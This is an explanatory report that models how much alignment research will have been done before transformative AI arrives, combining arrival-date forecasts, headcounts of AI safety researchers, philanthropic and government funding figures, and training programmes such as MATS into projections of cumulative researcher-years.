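# Projecting how alignment research effort will grow before transformative AI arrives

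## What is being projected and how it enters the estimate

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people checking them. Nobody knows how much of this research is needed to solve the problem, or when AI powerful enough to make a solution urgent will arrive. A projection of research effort estimates how much work researchers will have done by the time it does.

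The projection matters only to the extent that extra work reduces the danger from misaligned AI. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try" and thinks political will and heavy investment in safety work could bring existential risk from misaligned AI down to 7%. Someone who thinks alignment is trivial or impossible has much less reason to care about the projection.

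Transformative AI means AI that changes the world on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, as in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022). The arrival date is the year in which it comes. The unit of effort is the researcher-year, which is one person working full time on alignment for one year. Most headcounts use full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time people count as one. Cumulative effort is the total number of researcher-years from the start of the field to a given date, and required effort is the cumulative effort needed to solve alignment. The completion probability is the chance that cumulative effort reaches required effort before the arrival date. Most headcounts, however, cover the wider AI safety field, which includes evaluations, security, governance and advocacy as well as alignment.

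### The calculation

An effort trajectory is an assumed path of yearly research effort from now until transformative AI arrives. For each possible arrival date, the total effort is the sum of the yearly amounts up to that date, and the chance that the work is enough is the probability that the required effort is no larger than that total. The completion probability is the average of these chances, weighted by the probability of each arrival date. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if arrival is equally likely in 2030 and 2040, and the work done has a 10% chance of being enough by 2030 and a 30% chance by 2040, the completion probability is 20%.

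As a formula:

P = Σ p(t) × F(E(t)), summed over all arrival years t

E(t) = E₀ + Σ n₀ × (n(s) / n₀)^λ, summed over the years s from now to t

- P is the completion probability.
- p(t) is the probability that transformative AI arrives in year t.
- E(t) is cumulative effort by year t, and E₀ is the part of it that researchers have already put in.
- F(x) is the probability that required effort is x or less.
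- n(s) is the number of FTE researchers in year s, and n₀ is the number today. The values of n(s), year by year, are the effort trajectory.
- λ is the crowding exponent, a number between 0 and 1.

The crowding exponent determines how much yearly output rises as researchers are added. At 1, ten times as many people produce ten times the output. At 0.5, they produce only 10^0.5 times the output, a little over three times, so a field that grows from 100 people to 1,000 produces as much each year as about 316 people would have at the old productivity. With an exponent below 1, the timing of the work matters as well as the total. For example, if today's field has 100 people and the exponent is 0.5, 100 people working for ten years add 1,000 researcher-years to E(t), while 1,000 people working for one year add only about 316 for the same total working time.

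The closest published formula to this one is in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), which asks how fast philanthropists should spend their money to help artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. The paper multiplies the chance that AGI arrives in each year by the chance of success given arrival in that year, and integrates over all years. It sets the exponent on research spending at 0.3, so a tenfold rise in spending about doubles yearly progress. That value is more a placeholder than a finding. It applies to money rather than people, its 90% interval runs from 0.1 to 0.6, and Cook, who supplied the estimates, reports having thought about some of the parameters for no more than five minutes.

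Their model also discounts past research by about 3% a year as it loses relevance, whereas the formula above counts a researcher-year from 2015 at full value in 2040. The model covers only research paid for by one community of funders. They expect that leaving out everyone else's research is its biggest weakness, especially for people who think AGI is far off. A projection of the whole field's effort is meant to fill that gap.

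### The distribution of required effort

F is probably the input with the least evidence. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, proposed a way to reason about it from near-ignorance. He assumes that researchers solve a problem completely once their total effort reaches some threshold, and not at all before. For problems like alignment or fusion power, he argues, we do not know this threshold even to an order of magnitude. His rough test for such ignorance is that no tenfold range of difficulty deserves more than 30% of the probability. As an approximation, he spreads probability evenly over orders of magnitude, from the lowest plausible threshold x to the highest plausible threshold y. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is then log(z/x) / log(y/x).

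This means that every doubling of cumulative effort adds the same amount to the probability of solving the problem. If the required effort could lie anywhere between 1,000 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, each doubling adds about ten percentage points, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 adds as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000. If researchers have already spent 10,000 researcher-years without solving the problem, the range shrinks to between 10,000 and 1,000,000, and each further doubling adds about 15 points.

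There are reasons to choose a different distribution. The problem may have no solution, so the whole result needs to be multiplied by the probability that it has one. Cook and Corlouer replace the sharp threshold with an S-shaped curve, on which work achieves little at first, a lot in the middle range, and little again later. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, another spending model, keeps the threshold but gives it a log-normal distribution, which thins out towards the extremes.

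Others think we know much more than Cotton-Barratt's starting point allows. *How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026) compares alignment with historical projects by person-years, places it above the steam engine and probably below the Apollo programme, and guesses that the work is 10–20% done. If 10–20% is read as a share of effort, the required effort is five to ten times what the field has put in so far. This estimate is a guess from analogy, but it is much narrower than an even spread over three orders of magnitude. The paper concludes that the field is not on course to finish in time and proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate, which makes sense only if people can change the trajectory.

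### Three shapes for the effort trajectory

A trajectory is a line on a graph of yearly effort over time. Cumulative effort is the area under that line up to the arrival date, after the adjustment for crowding.

If the field keeps growing exponentially, it expands by a roughly constant percentage every year. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord explained that a movement might grow like this because its members spend part of their time recruiting new members, who do the same. Under exponential growth, most of the total work is done near the end of the period. A field that has always grown at 20% a year doubles in just under four years, and in each doubling period it does as much work as in its entire previous history.

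If growth flattens, headcount starts out much as it would under exponential growth and then levels off. Ord also expected this, once the "most easily reached or naturally interested people" had joined. After headcount levels off, cumulative effort keeps rising, but by the same amount each year. Before then, the two curves can look identical, so past headcounts are a poor guide to which one the field is on.

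In a late surge, effort stays modest for most of the period and climbs steeply in the last years, when people see signs that transformative AI is near. The climb might start in 2028 if it arrives in 2030, or in 2043 if it arrives in 2045, so anyone using the formula has to redraw n(s) for each arrival year.

A late surge could come from researchers moving over from other fields and from governments, companies and donors releasing funds they had held back. Cook and Corlouer include a version of this, a "fire alarm" at which funders learn exactly how long remains and spend a set share of their capital in that time. A surge could also come from AI systems doing the research themselves. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the usual plan as automating more and more of the research process and handing over primary responsibility once AI agents outperform humans at all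 the relevant tasks. In that case n(s) has to include AI work converted into the number of human researchers it replaces, and the conversion rate is open to dispute. People and money move only if enough people become alarmed, while AI labour depends on the systems being good enough and on developers choosing to use them for alignment research.

Apart from crowding, the formula counts early and late researcher-years equally. Ord's 2014 essay gives reasons why early work could be worth less or more than late work. People who work long before a danger arrives are, in his phrase, nearsighted and may pick the wrong problem. He thought it plausible that specific research done early had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. But some work is serial, meaning that its steps must follow one another and extra people cannot shorten it, so it has to start early. Ord was least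 sure of this last effect.

### Estimates that leave the trajectory unstated

Many people who estimate the chance of finishing in time never explicitly project the field's growth, but they still assume a growth path. Most often, they multiply today's headcount by the years remaining, which assumes that the field stops growing today. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted about 600 FTEs in technical AI safety, a wider group than alignment researchers. Twelve more years at that size come to 7,200 researcher-years. If the field instead grows from 600 at 21% a year, the rate the paper fits to past FTE numbers, the twelve years yield about 25,000 researcher-years, or the equivalent of about 13,000 at a crowding exponent of 0.5.

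Some estimates include growth in research effort only implicitly, through an assumed rate of progress. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* starts from a 50% risk of catastrophe if superintelligent AI appeared in 2022 and lowers it by about one percentage point for each year of alignment research, which gives about 50 years to solve the problem. The essay discusses growth in the number of researchers, which should speed progress up, and diminishing returns, which should slow it down. Its roughly linear trend is a guess at how these and other factors combine. A reader who expects the field to grow tenfold, or not at all, therefore cannot tell how to adjust the estimate.

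*How much does work in AI safety help the world?* introduces an online calculator, which Cotton-Barratt helped to design, where users estimate how large the safety research community will be when developers build the risky systems. One commenter objected that headcount near the end may not be very informative, since work done now is worth more per person. The reply was that eventual size is a convenient proxy for the whole path, and that the error is probably less than a factor of ten. That may be accurate enough for deciding on a career, but not for choosing between trajectories, which can easily differ by less than a factor of ten.

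The choice of growth assumption can reverse a practical conclusion. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares safety work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years with work aimed at AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute how much more total work the later problem would receive. Five answered, with ratios of 1.4, 5, 10, 20 and 30. If arrival falls in the middle of each period, constant effort would give a ratio of roughly four or five, so most of the group were assuming growth, but by very different amounts.

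He then ran two models on the median answers. In the first, extra work today has no effect on how much others do later, and work on the early scenario is about three times as valuable as work on the later one. In the second, extra work contributes to exponential growth that never levels off, and work on the later scenario is about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt calls these growth assumptions "probably unrealistic". He built the models to err in opposite directions and expects the truth to lie somewhere between them.

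### When transformative AI might arrive

The remaining input is p(t), and current forecasts of it are very wide. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) gives a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. Its threshold is AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord's forecast had not changed by July, when he recorded an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). In it he described this threshold as the deadline for alignment and said he could not rule out its arrival within nine months.

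Ord presents his forecast alongside those of two people who disagree with him and with each other. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Part of the 15-year gap exists because they are forecasting different events. The completion probability depends on the timing of the event Ord names, the point after which an alignment failure could not be undone. That point may come some years before or after the economic milestones that other forecasters use.

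Quoting each forecast as a single year hides how much the forecasts overlap. Kokotajlo is well known for expecting AI soon, yet his 80% interval stretches from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord divides his distribution by US presidential terms: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. Even on this forecast, the field has about a one in four chance of having more than a decade left, in which its growth could continue or stop. Ord suggests that combining the forecasts of several such experts into one distribution is a reasonable approach.

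Averaging over p(t) assumes that the arrival date and the effort trajectory are independent, which they probably are not. Cook and Corlouer, who make the same simplification, point out that heavy spending on safety may draw attention to AI and speed up investment in its capabilities, and that policy work might delay arrival. Capable AI systems may also speed up safety research.

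## How many people and how much money the field has

The formula requires a starting headcount and a growth rate. Public estimates of both come mostly from Stephen McAleese, who counted the people working in AI safety, organisation by organisation, in 2022 and again in September 2025. Nobody seems to have repeated the count since. Funding is easier to track because the large donors publish their commitments, and the newest figures run to November 2026. Neither the headcounts nor the funding figures separate alignment very cleanly from the rest of AI safety.

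### McAleese's two counts

The first count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, came to 277 technical researchers and 86 non-technical ones, which McAleese rounded to 300 and 100. Technical work meant machine learning and conceptual research, and non-technical work was mostly governance and policy. He listed the organisations he knew of and estimated how many full-time-equivalent staff at each worked on reducing existential risk from advanced AI. He used staff pages where they existed, and otherwise asked people who worked there, counted people who had written safety papers, or looked at LinkedIn.

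McAleese's range for the technical total runs from 99 to 558. He added up the lower bounds of all 22 rows in his table, then the upper bounds, so the true total could reach either end only if nearly every guess were wrong in the same direction. Deciding whom to count is probably a bigger source of error. The largest row, labelled "Other", has 80 independent researchers, trainees and graduate students who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, and who worked at none of the listed organisations. McAleese checked them by hand after a reader pointed out that several of the forum's top authors already appeared in other rows.

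McAleese's September 2025 count is the source of the 600 technical FTEs in the earlier twelve-year example, and it also includes about 500 non-technical FTEs. The technical list has 70 organisations, with 620 FTEs at those still active. He found the organisations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and compiles a report. He then estimated each one's FTEs by judgement, using the team page on its website, LinkedIn and published work. The largest entries are the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models (50 FTEs), the AI company Anthropic (40) and the research group Apart (40). Apart is also listed a second time with 10 FTEs, which McAleese acknowledged was a mistake when a reader pointed it out. A version of the post on another forum gives 604 active FTEs instead of 620.

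About 125 of the 620 are in rows that McAleese labels evaluations, security or forecasting. Subtracting them leaves a little under 500, the closest his data come to a headcount of alignment researchers, though this still includes the staff of training programmes and research hubs.

### People the counts miss or should not include

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations, leaving out many academics who work on AI safety more or less full-time without using the label. McAleese agreed. The researcher also said that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that do use the label. The technical list has one Chinese group, at Peking University, with 10 people. His own centre was also listed with 10, but he said the true figure was about 18.

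Safety researchers at AI companies are the hardest to count from outside. McAleese estimates that Anthropic has 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. He tried to include only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), and he inferred their size partly from published research agendas. A reader thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese lists all 40 Anthropic researchers under interpretability, so he may have left out the company's other safety teams or counted them in that category. He also acknowledges that including staff who work on safety some of the time could raise these numbers considerably.

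Olson (2026) wrote in a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that the people working on safety at AI companies might "fit on a single transatlantic flight". She counted about 3.4% of staff as working on safety, with roughly 200 people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Her OpenAI figure is 13 times McAleese's, but both can be right, because a count of safety roles can include content moderation, policy and adversarial testing of products as well as alignment research. An estimate of n₀ for the largest companies therefore depends on the definition used, which can change the result by a factor of ten.

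Other entries are too high. The non-technical list includes the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a broad research institute at Cambridge, at 25, but a member of the centre guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work concerns transformative AI. The largest non-technical entry, at 50, is the European AI Office, which helps run the EU's AI law.

Another reader estimated the net error from McAleese's own revisions. For 2016, the model in the first count shows fewer than 50 technical researchers, and the model in the second shows more than 100. The reader reasoned that if McAleese keeps finding people his earlier counts missed, the true number is probably 50–100% higher than the latest count, which would put the technical field at 900 to 1,200 FTEs in September 2025. This probably overstates the error because, as McAleese replied, part of the upward revision comes from a change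 in how he models the past.

### The growth rate

The 21% a year in that example comes from fitting an exponential curve to the 2025 data, and the same method gives 24% a year for technical organisations. The rounded counts, 300 and 600 three years apart, imply growth of 26% a year, while the unrounded counts, 277 and 620, imply 31%.

The fitted 21% a year depends on an assumption that makes growth look slower than it was. McAleese had no yearly headcounts, so he applied each organisation's 2025 headcount to every year since its founding. This gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. McAleese accepts that this makes the early estimates too high. Someone who was in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people, but the model shows about 50. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, he had assumed that each organisation grew in a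 straight line from zero, and got 28% a year.

Only three organisations on the technical list have a closing date, so the list probably omits groups that opened and folded before McAleese began counting. This would bias the estimate in the other direction, making the early counts too low and the growth rate too high. A reader thought the last points on the graph were starting to level off. McAleese attributed this to compiling the list in September, before all of the year's new organisations were visible.

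Most of the growth between the 2022 and 2025 technical tables came from organisations that the 2022 table did not list. The organisations it did list had 197 people in 2022, excluding the "Other" row, and between 200 and 235 in 2025, depending on which of Apart's two entries is wrong. Anthropic and DeepMind grew, while others shrank or closed. In 2025, about 240 people worked at organisations founded in 2023 or later, such as the AI Security Institute and the interpretability company Goodfire. The remaining 140 or so worked at groups that existed in 2022 but were not listed in the first count.

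Finding those 140 people made the field look as if it had grown. Adding them to the first count gives about 420 people for 2022, and growth from there to 620 is only 14% a year. That rate is too low, because some of the groups those 140 people belong to were smaller in 2022, and because the second count leaves out unaffiliated people, while the first included 80. If there were still 80 unaffiliated people in 2025, growth comes to about 19% a year.

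The data are therefore consistent with growth of about 15% to 30% a year. A rate in the low twenties is a reasonable middle estimate, but a technical field of 600 people would reach about 1,200 in five years at 15% and about 2,200 at 30%.

The non-technical count is a worse guide to growth. It rose from 86 to 489, which would be 78% a year, but nearly 300 of the 489 work at organisations that already existed in 2022. Several of these organisations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, were not on the first list. The 12 organisations in both counts went from 76 people to 166, or about 30% a year, and the Leverhulme Centre accounts for some of that increase, having gone from 4 to 25.

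### Safety papers at the main conferences

Conference papers give a second measure, which does not depend on a list of organisations. A language-model classifier used titles and abstracts to sort all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences, from 2019 to 2026, and labelled 2,328 of them as AI safety. The yearly number rose from 9 in 2019 to 48 in 2022, 744 in 2025 and 999 in 2026, with NeurIPS 2026 still to come. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

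Between 2022 and 2025 the number of safety papers grew about fifteenfold, while McAleese's technical headcount roughly doubled. Most of the extra papers came from outside the organisations he was counting. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text could be checked, 150 had an author or acknowledgement linking them to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 5 of 9 in 2019. These are lower bounds, because the check used a fixed list of organisations and could miss a credit deep in an appendix. Even so, a large part of the field appears to work in ordinary university and company groups, which supports the Berkeley researcher's complaint.

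The researcher-years those groups add are much harder to estimate. A doctoral student may write one safety paper and then change topics. The field's boundary is also unclear, and some of the increase from 101 papers in 2023 to 370 in 2024 may be work on language models that would have been classified differently a few years earlier. But the conference figures undercount safety organisations' work, much of which appears as preprints, reports and blog posts.

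The papers also give a rough idea of how much AI safety research is about alignment. Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Adversarial robustness, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and safeguards together account for 783. Alignment makes up about 30% of the papers if it includes alignment training, the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors, deception, control and the more theoretical topics, and 58% if it also includes interpretability.

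### What the largest funder commits

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

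Funding for technical AI safety alone is a closer measure of alignment funding than the broader total. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $46 million for technical AI safety in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. The 2025 figure is a little under half of that year's total. If the proportion holds, which isn't guaranteed, technical safety will receive over $400 million of the 2026 money.

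The same letter, from March 2026, warned that the foundation's AI giving might not "increase dramatically in 2026", because helping to start new organisations takes more staff time per dollar than renewing old grants. By September its AI commitments were on course to triple. The person running the largest fund in the field could not predict its giving six months ahead, so ten-year funding projections deserve very little confidence.

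All of these figures are commitments, which a funder typically records in full when it approves a grant. Coefficient Giving recently awarded more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, or about $35 million a year. It also awarded $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, or about $23 million a year. The foundation's largest AI safety grant is $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. If the average grant in 2026 ran for two years, $1 billion in commitments would pay for about $500 million of work a year. Yearly spending would still rise steeply, but later and more smoothly than commitments.

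### The other donors

Manifund, a platform on which donors fund projects in public, lists the field's funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. The table's 13 rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026.

| Funder | 2025 ($m) | Expected 2026 ($m) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own forecast |
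| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate; over $130m in grants was being finalised in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target in hiring material since taken down |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Target; over $60m raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Recommendations from its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Expected total of its first round |
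| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Estimate |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | Mostly estimates |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

The two totals suggest that funding a bit more than tripled, but about a third of the 2026 total, $650 million, is uncertain. It comes from the four rows from the OpenAI Foundation to Astralis, each of which is a target, a ceiling or a guess. As of 1 November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its grants under this programme, which also covers biological and cyber risks and the effects of AI on young people. A cautious version of the table would count nothing for the OpenAI Foundation, hold Longview and Macroscopic at their 2025 levels, and give Astralis only the $60 million it had raised by August. The 2026 total would then be about $1.35 billion, still 2.4 times the 2025 figure.

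Funders sometimes give less than they announced or gave before. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once said it would give $20 million a year to AI safety, but Manifund reports that this seems not to have happened. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had given $5–6 million a year to individuals and small projects, gave $1.2 million in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Payments can lag far behind commitments even at a growing funder such as the OpenAI Foundation, which by late September 2026 had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million.

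Some money also appears twice, since Coefficient's grants to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants, can show up in both rows. Manifund thinks such overlaps do not change the overall picture much. The first row gives $409 million for 2025, while Coefficient's own series gives $351 million. Manifund added up two of Coefficient's public grant lists, which include some work outside technical safety, security and fieldbuilding and leave out some large grants in those areas.

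The growth comes from fewer donors than the number of rows in the table suggests. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, long funded by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. Its 2026 main round came to $63 million, of which $34 million came from Tallinn and $29 million from Moskovitz, who is also contributing to Lightcone Commons. Without Moskovitz's money, the fund's giving has been roughly flat for four years. Forecasting the field's funding therefore largely means forecasting what Moskovitz and his wife will give, at least until the new donors that several of these funds are preparing for appear.

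Manifund also runs Trace, a database that by November had recorded $3.5 billion in AI safety grants going back to 2007. If the 2026 estimates are roughly right, funders will commit more than half that amount in that year alone.

### Governments, NVIDIA and the AI companies

Most public money for AI safety goes to evaluation and security. The British government's programme for alignment itself, the Alignment Project, is fairly small. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that it started in July 2025 with over £15 million and has since grown to £27 million (about $36 million) from governments, companies and foundations, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and 60 of them received grants. McAleese's technical list has 70 organisations. Not all 466 institutions have alignment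 researchers by his count, but they do have people who want funding to do alignment research.

The AI Security Institute, which runs the programme, is getting much more money for its general work. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a ‘world first’* reports an additional £120 million for the institute in the October 2026 budget. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) describes it as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates cutting-edge models. McAleese classifies all 50 of its technical staff as working on evaluations, so most of this money probably goes to AI safety in the broad sense and only a small part to alignment. The £100 million biosecurity lab announced in the same budget doesn't count as spending on either.

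In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run a joint programme called AI Forge. It pays for university research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance, with one-year awards of about $1.5 million.

On 14 October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA pledged $250 million to British AI safety research. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* reports that this is $50 million a year for five years. The pledge consists of access to computers, and NVIDIA set the dollar value itself. Most of it is for the wider British safety and security community, and NVIDIA says part will support three university groups working on AI agents and robotics. Computing power can make existing researchers more productive, but it does not pay salaries. Adding the full $250 million to the 2026 total would also count five years of support as one.

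None of the series includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which could be a large omission. Coefficient Giving notes that people working on safety at the big companies could earn millions of dollars a year. At an illustrative $1 million per person, the 90 company researchers on McAleese's technical list would cost $90 million a year, more than half of what the largest foundation committed to technical safety in 2025. At the same rate, Olson's figure of 200 people at OpenAI would imply $200 million a year for that company alone.

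### Money compared with people

The field's headcount was growing by roughly 15–30% a year when McAleese last measured it. Coefficient's commitments doubled in 2025 and are on course to nearly triple in 2026, and its technical safety grants more than tripled in 2025. Even on the cautious version of Manifund's table, philanthropic funding is growing several times faster in 2026 than headcount was when last measured.

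McAleese's headcount stops in September 2025, and most of the new money came after that. Hiring takes time, so the money committed in 2026 may not add people until 2027 or later. Coefficient's larger grants are also meant to pay for computing power and higher salaries, which raise spending without adding researchers.

In 2025, the field had roughly $500,000 per person, based on Manifund's figure of $566 million and McAleese's figure of 1,100 people in technical and non-technical work. If the field had grown by 30% by September 2026, near the top of the plausible range, it would have about 1,430 people, and the expected $1.85 billion would come to about $1.3 million each. The field would need about 3,600 people to keep funding per person at its 2025 level.

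## The view that the field will keep growing exponentially

McAleese expects the field's exponential growth to continue, and gave three reasons in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*. Safety research would keep getting more money, partly because AI companies would earn enough to pay for it. As AI systems got closer to AGI, people would need less imagination to take the risk seriously, so more of them would want to work on it. Researchers could also study systems that increasingly resembled the ones they were worried about. The first reason has held up well, since philanthropic funding has more than doubled in 2026 even on a cautious count.

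These are reasons to expect growth, but it will stay exponential only if recruitment rises in proportion to the size of the field, as in Ord's account of a movement whose members recruit new members. At 21% annual growth, every five researchers have to recruit about one more each year, in addition to replacing anyone who leaves.

### How researchers produce more researchers

The clearest example is MATS, a 10- to 12-week fellowship in Berkeley and London that pairs newcomers with established researchers. Nina Panickssery was a fellow there in 2023 under Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, then joined Anthropic and has since mentored several MATS cohorts. The summer 2026 cohort had 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Mentors come from the field, so a field twice as large could supply roughly twice as many.

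Organisations multiply in a similar way. Marius Hobbhahn and Jesse Hoogland, two more of Hubinger's fellows, now run Apollo Research and Timaeus, which together had 27 people in McAleese's 2025 count. Hobbhahn says in MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded a safety organisation or research team. Manifund reports that the incubator Halcyon Futures has helped launch 30 organisations in AI safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving opened Project Tailwind, which offers founders of new safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

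Early results also attract people from outside the field, which may explain many of the conference papers by groups with no visible link to it. The number of researchers with the "AI governance" tag on their Google Scholar profiles grew from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025.

It is unclear how much of this growth the field itself caused. MATS chose the success stories on its website, and some of the people in them would probably have entered safety research anyway.

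### The 2022 forecast and the 2025 count

The exponential view can be tested against McAleese's 2022 model, which projected that the number of technical researchers would grow by 28% a year and reach 1,000 by 2028. His written conclusion was more cautious. It projected that the field would grow from 300 people in 2022 to 1,000 in 2030, which requires growth of only 16% a year.

The model's forecast for 2025 was 484 people, 22% below the 620 that McAleese counted. Most of the error came from the starting point, because the fitted curve was at roughly 230 in 2022, when McAleese's count was 277. Growth of 28% a year from 277 would have given about 580.

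The forecast looks even better if the two counts cover the same organisations. Without the roughly 140 people at groups that McAleese missed in 2022, the 2025 total is about 480, almost exactly what the model predicted. But the model also included about 50 unaffiliated people, whom the 2025 count leaves out. If there were still 50 of them in 2025, the forecast was about 9% too low.

An older estimate shows similar growth. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that there were about 30 researchers in 2017 and 100 in 2022, an increase of 27% a year. Both figures are round numbers from a Twitter thread.

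The forecast passed its test, but this is weak evidence that growth is exponential. A field that added a constant 78 people a year (28% of the starting 277) would have reached about 510 by 2025. The counts are too uncertain to distinguish this from exponential growth over three years.

### The headcount in 2030 and after

If the technical field grows by 21% a year from 600 people in September 2025, it will reach 1,000 in mid-2028 and about 1,560 in September 2030, doubling every 3.6 years. The table shows the same calculation at four growth rates. It includes 2038 because that is Ord's median arrival year.

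| Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | People in 2030 | People in 2038 | Net additions, 2025–26 | Net additions, 2029–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.0 | 1,210 | 3,700 | 90 | 157 |
| 21% | 3.6 | 1,560 | 7,150 | 126 | 270 |
| 26% | 3.0 | 1,910 | 12,100 | 156 | 393 |
| 40% | 2.1 | 3,230 | 47,600 | 240 | 922 |

The rates of 15%, 21% and 26% all fit McAleese's data. The 40% rate is much faster than anything he measured, but it is a useful comparison because a commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the number of researchers working to make AI more capable is growing by 30–40% a year. If that estimate is right, alignment research could grow exponentially for a decade and still become a smaller share of AI research.

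Errors in the starting headcount carry through to every later year. If the true figure in 2025 was 900 to 1,200, as one reader's estimate of the undercount implies, 21% annual growth gives 2,300 to 3,100 people in 2030. If the count starts from the roughly 500 people left after removing evaluations, security and forecasting, the same rate gives about 1,300.

McAleese compared the field with projects such as the Human Genome Project and CERN, which each had about 3,000 researchers, according to rough figures he got from ChatGPT with web search. At 21% growth, the technical field would reach 3,000 people in early 2034.

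### Whether the training programmes can supply enough people

To grow by 21% a year, the technical field needed about 126 additional people in the year to September 2026 and will need 270 in the year to September 2030. These are net figures, so the field has to recruit more people than that to replace those who leave. If, for illustration, 10% of researchers left each year, it would have to recruit about 190 people in the earlier year and 400 in the later one.

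MATS has the most complete numbers of any programme. It has had 631 participants since late 2021, and it moved to three cohorts a year in autumn 2026. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. If all three cohorts were as large as the one in summer 2026, it would train 360 people a year, and at that rate 270 of them would go on to work in these areas. In theory, MATS could supply all the growth needed in 2029–30 without getting any bigger.

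That calculation overstates how many researchers MATS adds, because MATS also trains people in policy, biosecurity and organisation-building, and some fellows would have entered the field without it. MATS had 527 alumni by May 2026. If three quarters of them work in the field, that is close to 400 people, but McAleese's count of technical researchers rose by only 343 between 2022 and 2025, across every route into the field. Some of the 400 must have replaced people who left, taken non-technical jobs, or joined groups that he didn't count. If every two placements add one technical researcher, 270 placements a year would add 135. That is about enough for 21% growth today but only half of what the same growth rate would require in 2029–30.

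The placement rate may be too high as well. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of five cohorts, notes that the MATS alumni survey is voluntary and over-represents engaged and successful alumni. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, part of the same analysis, reports that 83% to 100% of each cohort's respondents said they worked at an AI safety organisation. MATS's figure of 75% is lower, so it probably comes from a check that covered more alumni.

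The Anthropic Fellows Program has grown the fastest. Anthropic planned its pilot for 10 to 15 people, and more than 200 have taken part since early 2025, or well over 100 a year. Fellows spend four months on a research project with an Anthropic mentor, and over 65% have published work from it. More than 35% of past fellows went on to work full-time on safety at Anthropic, and others joined safety teams elsewhere. At 35%, 200 fellows would mean 70 new staff, compared with the 40 technical safety researchers McAleese listed at the company in 2025, so his figure is out of date or was too low to begin with.

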